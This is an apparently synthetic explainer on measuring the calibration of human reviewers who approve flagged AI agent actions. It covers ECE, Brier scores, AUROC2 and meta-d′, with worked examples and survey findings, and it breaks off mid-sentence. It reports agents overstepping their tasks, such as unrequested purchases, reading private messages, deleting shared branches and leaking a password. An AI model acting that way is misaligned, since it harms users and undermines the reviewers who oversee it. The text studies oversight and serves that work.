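# Calibration of human reviewers who approve or reject flagged AI actions

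## What a reviewer of flagged AI actions decides, and what calibration means

Many AI systems can run commands, send messages, delete files and spend money. To limit the damage from bad actions, developers often have a person check actions first. A *flagged action* is an action or output that a rule, a model or a policy has sent to a person before it takes effect, and the *reviewer* is the person who approves or rejects it. A reviewer is well calibrated if about 90% of the decisions they feel 90% sure of turn out to be right, and the same holds at other levels of confidence.

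Suppose a developer has asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, and its next step is to run the project's tests. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program stops and displays a box headed "Bash command" (Bash is a language for typing instructions to a computer). The box contains a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command itself, `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can say yes, say yes and skip the question for similar commands in future, say yes and hand later reviews to an automated check, or say no, but none of these answers records how sure the developer was.

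### From flag to outcome

In Claude Code, flags come mostly from written rules. The program checks each command against deny, ask and allow rules, in that order, and applies the first one that matches. Commands that only read files usually run without a prompt, while a command the program cannot parse triggers a prompt even if it is harmless. A reviewer can learn little from this kind of flag about how dangerous a command is.

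Other designs flag actions on better evidence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, has three triggers: a preset rule, the agent's own uncertainty, and an unusual pattern, such as mounting cost, that a coordinating program detects across the whole job. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, distinguishes asking the user to judge every action from asking only after an automatic check has found a violation. When the reviewer sees every action, nearly all are probably fine, but an automatic check may leave a far higher share of bad ones.

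The reviewer usually sees only the text of the action and perhaps a line of description, which can be too little to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The command appears to match the request, but whether it was right depends on whether the user meant only the copies on their own machine, and the reviewer can't tell that from the command.

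If the reviewer approves the action, it runs. If the reviewer rejects it with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues, often with a different approach. If the reviewer rejects it without a comment in the main conversation, the agent stops. The reviewer can also choose not to be asked again. The program can save that choice as a standing rule, so that later commands of the same form are not sent to the reviewer.

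Two possible decisions and two kinds of action make four outcomes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, supplies numbers for each. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds watched over an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, and approved or denied each of its 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond them: buying a $25 lounge pass, for example, or reading the user's private messages. Pooled over all 34 people, the results come to these counts:

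| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable action** | 352 (the work proceeds) | 22 (useful work stops or takes a detour) |
| **Harmful or wrong action** | 96 (the harm goes through) | 142 (the reviewer prevents the harm) |

### The basic terms

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong flagged actions that the reviewer rejects. Yan's participants rejected 142 of 238, or about 60%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of acceptable flagged actions that the reviewer rejects. Yan's participants rejected 22 of 374, or 6%. The *base rate* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful or wrong. In Yan's study it was seven out of 18, or 39%, which is far higher than a developer would see with an agent that keeps asking to run tests.

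Reviewers also differ in their *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence of a problem they need before rejecting an action. Someone who rejects every unfamiliar command has a low threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so a high catch rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is good at telling problematic actions from acceptable ones.

*Stated confidence* is how likely the reviewer says the decision is to be right, for example, "I approve this, and I am 80% sure that is the correct call." *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions at that confidence level that turn out right. A well-calibrated reviewer who makes 50 decisions at 90% confidence and 50 at 60% would get about 45 of the first 50 right and about 30 of the other 50.

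*Confidence discrimination* is how well a reviewer's confidence separates their right decisions from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, write that researchers often confuse it with calibration when they interpret data. Psychologists call it "metacognitive sensitivity" (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). A reviewer who gives 75% confidence on all 100 decisions and gets 75 right is perfectly calibrated on those decisions, but their confidence doesn't help tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

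The reverse also happens. A reviewer might state 99% confidence on 50 decisions and get 40 right, then state 90% on another 50 and get 20 right. The reviewer is less confident in the group with more errors, but much too confident in both. The *overconfidence gap*, which is mean stated confidence minus the share of decisions that were right, is 34.5 percentage points.

Some authors use "calibration" only for this overall comparison. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a person who believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right and actually did. The level-by-level definition is stricter, because overconfidence on hard cases and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out in an average.

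### Other things that people call calibration

Engineers call a model calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. This affects reviewers indirectly, because some systems use the model's confidence to decide what a person sees. Yan built a classifier that labels software tools by what they can do (spend, send, delete and so on) and sends any label with confidence below 0.6 to the user. Only three of 120 tools fell below that threshold. In a simulation where the user had banned a category of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and sending the doubtful ones to a person reduced that only to 11%. The classifier was confident in most of its mistakes, so no reviewer would have seen them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed a developer who had found the same problem in an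 agent's written reasoning, which was wrong perhaps one time in ten but sounded just as sure when it was.

"Trust calibration" concerns the user's attitude to the system, specifically whether they rely on the AI about as much as it deserves. Researchers also call this appropriate reliance. A developer can know that an agent errs on one command in 50 and still have no idea which of today's approvals was the mistake.

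Content moderators hold "calibration sessions" to agree on how to read a policy. Several of them judge the same posts and compare answers. A team can reach perfect agreement and still be wrong, or be right but badly underconfident, and the sessions don't require anyone to state a probability. Policy writers use the word even more loosely when they ask for oversight "calibrated to the risk", meaning in proportion to it. From here on, "calibration" without a qualifier means the reviewer's calibration.

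### Why confidence matters when the answer is yes or no

A reviewer clicks the same button to approve an action at 98% confidence as at 55%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, argues that a record of accept and reject decisions alone is no evidence that the reviewer could tell good from bad, and that without a measure of calibration, a considered approval looks identical to one given without thought. The survey is right about bare records. The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, could come from careful people reading harmless commands or from people who read nothing. But measuring calibration also requires knowing which actions should have been approved, and with that knowledge, the catch rate and false rejection rate already provide substantial evidence of whether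 the reviewer can tell good from bad.

A reviewer's confidence adds information at the moment of decision, before anyone knows the true answer. A doubtful reviewer can take a second look, hold the action for an hour or pass it to a colleague. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar. When the agent requests to delete files, the developer asks why and, if the reason is sound, prefers to delete them personally.

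Psychologists have found that people use their confidence in this way. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants judged colours and could choose to see the evidence again. They did so more often in conditions where their confidence was lower. Once the statistical model included confidence, neither accuracy nor response time reliably predicted the choice.

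This works well only when confidence matches accuracy. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* tested people's judgement of news headlines on democracy, ecology and social justice, where their confidence fitted their accuracy poorly. Participants asked for extra information about 42% of the time on average. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review that discusses the study, they still wanted it more when they felt less sure. They therefore mostly sought information about the wrong headlines. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, describe the same danger in medicine, where a person who is too sure of a diagnosis stops looking for the symptom that would overturn it.

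Discrimination matters when an organisation chooses which decisions to recheck. Say a reviewer has decided 200 flagged actions and got 20 wrong, and a colleague has time to recheck 20. The 20 least confident decisions could contain most of the errors if the reviewer's confidence discriminates well, but only about two, the same as a random draw, if it does not discriminate at all. Calibration matters when the organisation sets a fixed rule, such as requiring a second opinion on any decision made with less than 80% confidence. A reviewer who never reports less than 90% will never trigger that rule, even if their confidence ranks the decisions well.

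### Three older bodies of evidence

Researchers have only recently begun to study people who approve AI agents' actions. Most of what we know about this kind of work comes from three older settings, and each differs from agent review in ways that limit how far its findings apply.

Clinical alerts are the closest in form. A doctor enters an order for a drug, and the software warns that it may interact badly with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert by going ahead anyway, which corresponds to approving a flagged action. Much of the work on *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many of them, especially irrelevant ones, also comes from this setting. But the doctor chose the flagged order, knows the patient and believed the order was right before the alert appeared. Someone reviewing an agent's action did not make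 the choice and may not understand it well; one of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level". The doctor therefore has better grounds for going ahead, but also more pride at stake. It is hard to say in advance which matters more, so hospital override rates are a poor guide to what agent reviewers will approve.

Content moderators, like agent reviewers, judge a high volume of material that somebody else produced, one item at a time. Moderators apply a written policy, and much of what they need is on the screen. Agent reviewers often have to judge a command by what the user meant, and its effect depends on the state of a computer system that they may not be able to see. An agent's deletion may also be permanent, whereas a platform can usually restore a post that a moderator removed by mistake, though it cannot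 undo the harm from a post left up.

In studies of AI-assisted decisions, a person receives an AI's recommendation on a question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and then gives their own answer. Approval triggers no action, because the AI is giving advice rather than waiting to act. The participant can also work out the answer unaided, which a reviewer who sees only a one-line shell command often cannot do. The word "override" can be confusing, because in this literature it means rejecting the AI's proposal, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert lets the order through.

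### How people supervise agents in 2026

There is less direct evidence on agent review, and much of it is self-reported. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim and 21% that they approve by default. Many look at only one feature, such as the file name. People reported paying more attention to riskier requests, with 77% saying they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. In response to a separate question about permissions in general, 70% said they paid close attention, which seems inconsistent with the 48% who said they read requests carefully.

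Approving single actions is also only part of the job. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work, and checking the result. The developers talked most about checking the result and rarely watched in real time. Usage data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) are consistent with a move away from step-by-step approval. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

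The defaults have since moved the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and recommends human decisions at set points that depend on risk and reversibility. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Human reviewers therefore see fewer actions, and the ones they see are more likely to be hard to judge.

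People who oversee an AI may not know how well they are doing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceived oversight (feeling attentive), behavioural oversight (visibly checking things) and effective oversight (checking what would reveal the problem). Of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed, some skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake, while others had stopped evaluating without noticing. One noticed only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

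## How calibration is measured and why it differs from accuracy

To measure a reviewer's calibration, an organisation needs to know how sure the reviewer said they were of each decision and whether the decision was right. Suppose it has this information for three reviewers who each judged the same 1,000 flagged actions, 100 of which are harmful.

Reviewer A approves all 1,000 actions and says "90% sure" every time. Reviewer B rejects 120, of which 80 are harmful, and says "99% sure" every time. Reviewer C approves and rejects the same actions as B, but says "99% sure" on 900 of them and "50% sure" on the other 100. C is right on 891 of the 900 and on 49 of the 100.

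Reviewer A approves all 1,000 actions and is right 900 times because 900 of them are acceptable, so a program that approves everything would do equally well. B and C each catch 80 of the 100 harmful actions, while A catches none. B and C also each reject 40 acceptable actions, so each is right 940 times. C is more useful than B because C gives some warning of which decisions may be wrong. The standard measures of confidence vary in how well they capture these differences.

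### The calibration curve and its summaries

To draw a *calibration curve*, an analyst sorts the decisions into bins by stated confidence, then plots the share of decisions in each bin that were right against the bin's mean stated confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Overconfidence puts points below it. A's curve is a single point on the diagonal, at 90% stated and 90% right. B's is a single point at 99% stated and 94% right. C's has two points, at 99% stated and 99% right, and at 50% stated and 49% right.

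The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap:

gap = c̄ − a

Here c̄ is the mean stated confidence over all decisions and a is the share that were right. The gap is zero for A, 5 percentage points for B and 0.1 points for C. On this measure alone A ranks above B, although A caught nothing. A's gap is zero because A states the same confidence every time, and that number matches its overall accuracy. B could also close its gap by saying 94% every time, without knowing any more about which decisions were wrong.

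The gap also lets opposite errors cancel. A reviewer who says 95% on 500 decisions and 75% on another 500, and gets 85% of each group right, has a gap of zero. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, prevents this cancelling by taking the size of the difference in each bin before averaging:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

N is the total number of decisions, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that were right, and cₖ is their mean stated confidence. The reviewer with two kinds of error has an ECE of 0.10. A, B and C have ECEs of 0, 0.05 and 0.001, so A still has the best score.

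*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) covers 82 measures, most of them built for machine classifiers, and lists seven weaknesses of expected calibration error (ECE). One is that a reviewer can get a perfect score by giving the overall average as the probability in every case.

Measured expected calibration error (ECE) tends to fall as a reviewer makes more decisions, even if the reviewer's underlying calibration stays the same. If a perfectly calibrated reviewer makes 20 decisions at 90% confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 90% by about 5 points on average, through chance alone. After 2,000 such decisions, the average difference is about half a point. A new reviewer will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than a veteran even if the two are equally well calibrated, and a fair comparison needs equal numbers of decisions or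 error bars.

ECE also gives a one-point gap between confidence and accuracy the same weight everywhere on the scale. If a reviewer reports 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time, the ECE is under 0.01, but the reviewer made one error in 100 decisions when the stated confidence implied one in 1,000. That tenfold difference is the one that matters when reviewers approve nearly everything with near certainty, and analysts will see it only by looking at the error rates directly.

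Equal-width bins work poorly when a reviewer reports more than 90% confidence on nearly every decision, because almost all the data falls in one bin and the others hold only a handful of cases each. Lane describes variants that address parts of this problem. Adaptive calibration error puts the same number of decisions in every bin. Maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin alone, which suits safety-critical work but is very unstable when that bin holds few decisions.

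### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the difference between stated confidence and outcome for each decision, squares it, and averages:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence stated on decision i, and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A right decision at 99% scores 0.0001, a wrong one at 99% scores 0.98, and any decision at 50% scores 0.25. A's 900 right decisions score 0.01 each and the 100 wrong ones score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.090. B scores 0.059 and C scores 0.034. The Brier score is the first of these measures to rank the three reviewers sensibly, but it does so mostly for reasons other than calibration.

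Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In the form that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives for yes-or-no events:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

*Reliability* is calibration error, so zero is perfect. The name can be confusing because Fleming and Lau list "reliability" as another name for confidence discrimination. *Resolution* is large when the share of right decisions is much higher at some confidence levels than at others. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall share of right decisions, not on how uncertain the reviewer feels, and is largest when that share is 50%.

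The split is exact when everyone in a bin has stated the same probability. As Lane points out, it therefore suits people, who tend to say 80% or 90%, better than it suits software, which rarely produces the same probability twice.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions right | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
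| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.0564 | 0.0564 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0589 | 0.0339 |

B scores better than A only because B is right more often, which lowers the uncertainty term by 0.0336. B's poor calibration offsets 0.0025 of that reduction. B and C are right equally often, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from their confidence, and nine-tenths of it is due to resolution.

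*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives a formula that helps show how strongly accuracy affects the Brier score. If the true chance of an event is q and a person states p, the expected score is (p − q)² above its minimum. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time but says 80% therefore scores only 0.01 worse than if they had said 90%. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, compared with 0.09 for one who is right 90% of the time and says so. In this example, a ten-point drop in accuracy worsens the score by 0.07, seven times as much as understating confidence by ten points.

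The same formula makes the Brier score *strictly proper*, meaning that reviewers get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. This matters when their pay depends on the score.

Two of the misconceptions Hoessly discusses apply to reviewers. A low Brier score doesn't establish good calibration, as B's lead over A illustrates, and an organisation can't compare scores between queues with different base rates. If A moved to a queue where only 1% of actions were harmful, approved everything and said "99% sure", A would score 0.0099, much better than C's 0.034 on the harder queue, while catching no harmful actions.

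Good discrimination does not guarantee a good Brier score. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time, because the person reports 80% confidence in answers that are always wrong.

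### Approvals and rejections need separate figures

B's 5-point gap combines a small gap on approvals with a much larger one on rejections. B approved 880 actions and was right about 860 of them, or 97.7%. B rejected 120 and was right about 80 of them, or 66.7%. B reported 99% confidence in every decision, so the gap is 1.3 points on approvals and 32.3 points on rejections. Approvals outnumber rejections by about seven to one, so the overall figure mostly reflects the approvals.

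Even C's nearly perfect curve could hide a problem of this kind. Suppose C's 100 doubtful decisions are 70 rejections, 35 of them right, and 30 approvals, 14 of them right. That leaves 50 confident rejections, 45 of them right. C was 99% confident in these rejections but right on only 90%, and nobody would notice the 9-point gap in a curve that combines them with 850 confident approvals.

Separate figures also show where a second look would prevent the most harm. On the same assumed split, 16 of the 20 harmful actions that C approved are among the 30 doubtful approvals, so a colleague who rechecked those 30 before the actions ran could stop most of the harm that C missed. With B, the colleague could recheck all 120 rejections and find 40 of the 60 errors without any confidence data, but would find none of the harmful approvals.

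An organisation can largely separate approvals from rejections by asking reviewers "How likely is it that this action is harmful?" instead of "How likely is it that your decision is right?" An approval at 99% confidence then becomes a 1% chance of harm, and a rejection at 99% confidence becomes a 99% chance of harm. Approvals and rejections mix only near 50%.

Each reviewer's total Brier score stays the same but its components change, because the squared error is the same whether the reviewer states the probability of being right or the probability of harm. Uncertainty is now 0.09 for all three reviewers, since it depends on the base rate of harm and no longer on how often each was right. B's reliability term rises from 0.0025 to 0.0127, because B's accurate approvals are no longer averaged with the badly overconfident rejections. B's resolution rises from zero to 0.0438, because resolution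 now reflects how well B tells harmful actions from acceptable ones. The analyst must therefore say which question the reviewers answered, since resolution describes how well reviewers know their own errors when they state the probability of being right, but mainly how good they are at the job when they state the probability of harm.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used the second kind of question and found that calibration changed separately from accuracy. In it, 300 people with no medical training looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements with the right answer shown after each, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each, and then a final set with no feedback. The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone, but three groups of 100 saw its predictions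 in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly near 0% or 100%. A control group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

All three groups classified about 67% to 70% of the cells correctly at the start, and all improved by about 3 or 4 percentage points. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, where the reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Resolution rose slightly in that group, but not clearly more than in the others. People in this group had learned to sound less certain in general, but there was no sign that they had learned which cells to be less certain about. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the three displays worked equally well.

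The experiment also tested calibration without relying on bins alone. Its researchers fitted a smooth curve, a straight line on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the true frequency = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

Calibration is perfect when the slope α is 1 and β is 0. A slope below 1 means that people's stated probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%. In the group with the cautious display, the slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring β, which was small, a stated 95% corresponded to a true frequency of about 70% at the start and 83% at the end, so the group was still much too confident. These people were novices at one visual task, tested within the hour, and nobody has checked whether the effect lasts or extends to experienced reviewers.

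### Measuring whether confidence picks out the errors

C's 100 doubtful decisions contain 51 of C's 60 errors, while a random 100 of B's decisions would contain about six errors. None of the calibration measures isolates this advantage.

The usual measure of confidence discrimination is the *area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, or AUROC2. "Type 2" means that the person is judging their own answers rather than the outside world. The analyst picks a confidence cut-off, such as 80%, and calculates the share of right decisions and the share of wrong decisions that lie above it. Those two shares make one point on a graph. Repeating this for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the score.

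C used only two confidence levels, so there is one useful cut-off. C's confidence was above it for 891 of 940 right decisions (94.8%) and nine of 60 wrong ones (15%). The area under the ROC curve is 0.90, which is the chance that C was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A and B never varied their confidence, so both score 0.5, the same as expected from random confidence.

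AUROC2 uses only the order of the confidence levels. If C had said 60% and 55% instead of 99% and 50%, the area would still be 0.90, but calibration would be very poor. AUROC2 therefore has to be used alongside a calibration measure.

Easier decisions also make people look better at judging their own decisions. Someone who guesses at random on every case will be right about half the time, but could not tell which guesses were right, however good their self-knowledge. *Meta-d′* (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is an attempt to allow for this. It builds on d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a person separates two kinds of case, here harmful and acceptable actions. For any given d′ and decision threshold, the theory also predicts the type 2 curve of a person who makes the best possible use of the same evidence when stating confidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ whose predicted curve best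 fits the confidence the person actually gave.

Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-Ratio. A value of 1 means that the person uses all the evidence behind the decision when judging their confidence. At 0.7, according to Fleming and Lau, 30% of that evidence is lost when the person makes the confidence judgement.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) evaluates 17 such measures using six large existing datasets. To see how much each measure depends on accuracy, Rahnev computed it separately for easy and hard versions of the same visual tasks, such as deciding which of two squares contains more dots. The differences between easy and hard were very large for AUROC2 (2.29 standard deviations) and meta-d′ (2.47). For M-Ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, the difference was −0.18, so dividing by d′ removes most of the dependence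 on accuracy but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrected considerably more.

A reviewer of simple file edits may have a higher AUROC2 than a reviewer of database changes only because file edits are easier to review.

The measures also respond to how confident a person generally is. Fleming and Lau recommended AUROC2 partly because, in theory, a person's general tendency to report high confidence should not affect it. When Rahnev artificially shifted people's ratings up or down, AUROC2 rose with general confidence by about half a standard deviation, and M-Ratio by about a quarter. People's tendency to favour one answer over the other seemed to matter little, but that finding comes from only ten participants.

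These measures are hard to apply to reviewers of AI actions. Rahnev excluded anyone who gave the same answer on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. That rule would exclude A, who approves everything, and B and C, who approve 88%. A developer who approves nearly every request from a coding agent would be further over the limit than B and C. The six datasets also come from visual tasks with only two possible answers. Rahnev advises using a single level of difficulty, but a real queue mixes easy commands with very hard ones.

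Measuring how well a single reviewer's confidence tracks their errors also requires many decisions. When Rahnev split each person's data in half and compared the two scores, the correlation averaged 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed much less well. With 400 trials a day, the agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for AUROC2 and only 0.42 for M-Ratio. Average confidence was more stable, with agreement above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. One day's work therefore gives a good estimate of how confident a person tends to be, but a much less reliable estimate of how well that confidence tracks their errors. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals.

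Those figures come from tasks on which people made many mistakes. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time makes eight errors in 400 decisions, so any measure that compares right decisions with wrong ones depends on those eight. For most organisations, it makes sense to report AUROC2 for groups of reviewers doing similar work, along with the number of errors, and to leave M-Ratio to researchers.

### Probabilities, ratings and behaviour

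In many studies, participants rate their confidence on a scale from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. These ratings can show discrimination. If a reviewer is right on 97% of the decisions they rate 5 and 70% of those they rate 3, the ratings carry information about accuracy, and researchers can use them to compute AUROC2 and meta-d′. But the ratings can't show calibration in the strict sense, because a 5 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. Fleming and Lau point out that a "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas anyone can check a probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right.

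An organisation can define its ratings, for instance by telling reviewers that 5 means "at least 95% sure". Each rating is then a coarse probability that analysts can test. Alternatively, the organisation can leave the scale undefined and use how often each reviewer's past 5s were right to predict how often future ones will be. These forecasts may be good, but they are the organisation's rather than the reviewer's, so they don't show whether the reviewer is overconfident.

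People who report probabilities round to the nearest 5% or 10%, and many favour the extremes. In the blood-cell experiment, almost half of the early answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Rounding can affect the result because an answer of exactly 20% could go in either of two bins. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* computed the scores both ways and averaged them.

Asking reviewers how likely their decision is to be "right" is ambiguous. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects a command that has a 20% chance of wiping a database. The reviewer could truthfully answer 99%, meaning that rejecting it was sensible, or 20%, meaning that the command was harmful. An analyst who scores the 99% against whether the command was harmful will mistake the reviewer's caution for gross overconfidence. Asking for the probability that the action is harmful avoids this ambiguity and still lets the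 reviewer reject actions that have a low probability of harm.

Behaviour can be a misleading substitute for asking reviewers how confident they are, although using it would take less effort. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analysed six months of records from an accounting service, covering 541,621 reviews of an AI's bookkeeping entries by 483 people. The study scored each person's apparent expertise on how long they took, how seldom they reversed their own decisions and how consistent they were. It then measured how many of each person's corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer overturned them. Among people who rarely reversed themselves, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%, yet the second group had the higher behavioural score, 76.2 against 70.1.

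Sinha and Pandey call the second group overconfident and their analysis a study of calibration, but nobody asked these reviewers how sure they were. They might have been confident and wrong, or indifferent, or working from a different idea of the right category. The paper defines a calibrated reviewer as one who corrects the model when and only when it is wrong, which is a definition of accuracy. The size of the contrast between the two groups is also partly a result of the researchers forming them by survival rates. The reversal in the profile scores does not depend on how the groups were formed, and it is good evidence against reading quick, unhesitating decisions as a sign of justified confidence.

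### Before or after the click

How closely confidence tracks accuracy depends on when people are asked for it. In *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016), people worked on anagrams and then judged whether a word on the screen was the solution. Some rated their confidence before responding and others afterwards. Confidence was related to accuracy in every condition, but more weakly when people rated it before responding.

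Asking for the decision and the confidence at once, for instance with buttons marked "approve, sure" and "approve, unsure", saves a click, but people may mix up how sure they are with how much they favour an answer. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* raises this possibility for an experiment in which people judged the length of lines while the researchers made one answer more common or better paid. To rule it out, the researchers repeated the experiment and asked about confidence after the choice. A reviewer who knows that most actions are fine favours approval in the same way.

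The timing of a confidence report can reverse how confidence in wrong answers varies with difficulty. According to *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, when people report choice and confidence together, they are often more confident in their wrong answers on easy cases than on hard ones. When they report confidence afterwards, they are less confident in their wrong answers on easy cases. A plausible reason is that a strong first impression sometimes misleads people who answer as soon as they feel ready, and a moment later they have had time to notice the mistake. Two organisations with equally good reviewers could therefore get different AUROC2 figures if their forms collect confidence at different times.

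Asking for a confidence rating can also affect people's decisions. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* points out that a rating given after a decision can influence only later decisions, while one given before or during it can influence that decision too. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, traced the effect to the word "confident". People's performance changed when a rating question contained that word, even if the question wasn't about how well they were doing, and the change disappeared when the researchers reworded the confidence question without it.

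The best time to ask a reviewer a question such as "How likely is it that this action is harmful?" is just after they approve or reject a flagged action, before anyone knows the outcome. The software should hold the action until the reviewer answers. Otherwise, a reviewer might approve a deletion and put the chance of harm at 40% only after the files are gone.

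## How to find out whether a decision was right

Scoring reviewers A, B and C required knowing which of the 1,000 actions were harmful. In ordinary review, people rarely find this out. A rejected action never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. If a reviewer approves a harmful action, the harm may surface late or never. Someone who approves the deletion of "old branches" may hear of the mistake months later, when a colleague looks for unfinished work. If a reviewer lets an agent copy a password to an outside server, people may never connect a later break-in with that approval.

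Even people who can see all the facts may disagree about whether an action was acceptable. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had three computer science students judge 156 actions proposed by an agent. For each action, they chose between going ahead, asking permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. All three gave the same answer for 79 actions, two of the three agreed on 70, and the remaining seven had no majority. Students cast 53% of their votes for going ahead across 12 scenarios in which the user had not asked for the action, such as moving a meeting when the user had asked only to hear about calendar conflicts. Yan's experiment counted every action beyond the assigned tasks as harmful, so its 60% catch rate might be quite different if these students had judged which actions were acceptable.

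How much people disagree depends on the question. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people agreed in 84% of cases on whether an agent had handled a customer's request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed company policy. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged whether agents' actions were safe and were unanimous on 70 of 84 actions. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same written guide to mark which of 56 agent actions needed someone to step in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three.

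Whether a decision was right sometimes depends on the user. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. About 46% approved a command that displays the settings file of the user's terminal. This is harmless if the file contains no secrets, but it leaks any access keys that a developer stores there.

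### Outcomes exist only for approved actions

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, named the difficulty that arises when people's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. In their bail example, unless the judge releases a defendant, the court can't learn whether that defendant would have missed the hearing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had accepted.

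Reviewer B, who was 99% sure of every decision, approved 880 actions and rejected 120. Suppose that every harm B approved comes to light. The organisation then knows that 860 approvals were right and 20 were wrong, and knows nothing about the 120 rejections. They could all be mistakes, or all be correct:

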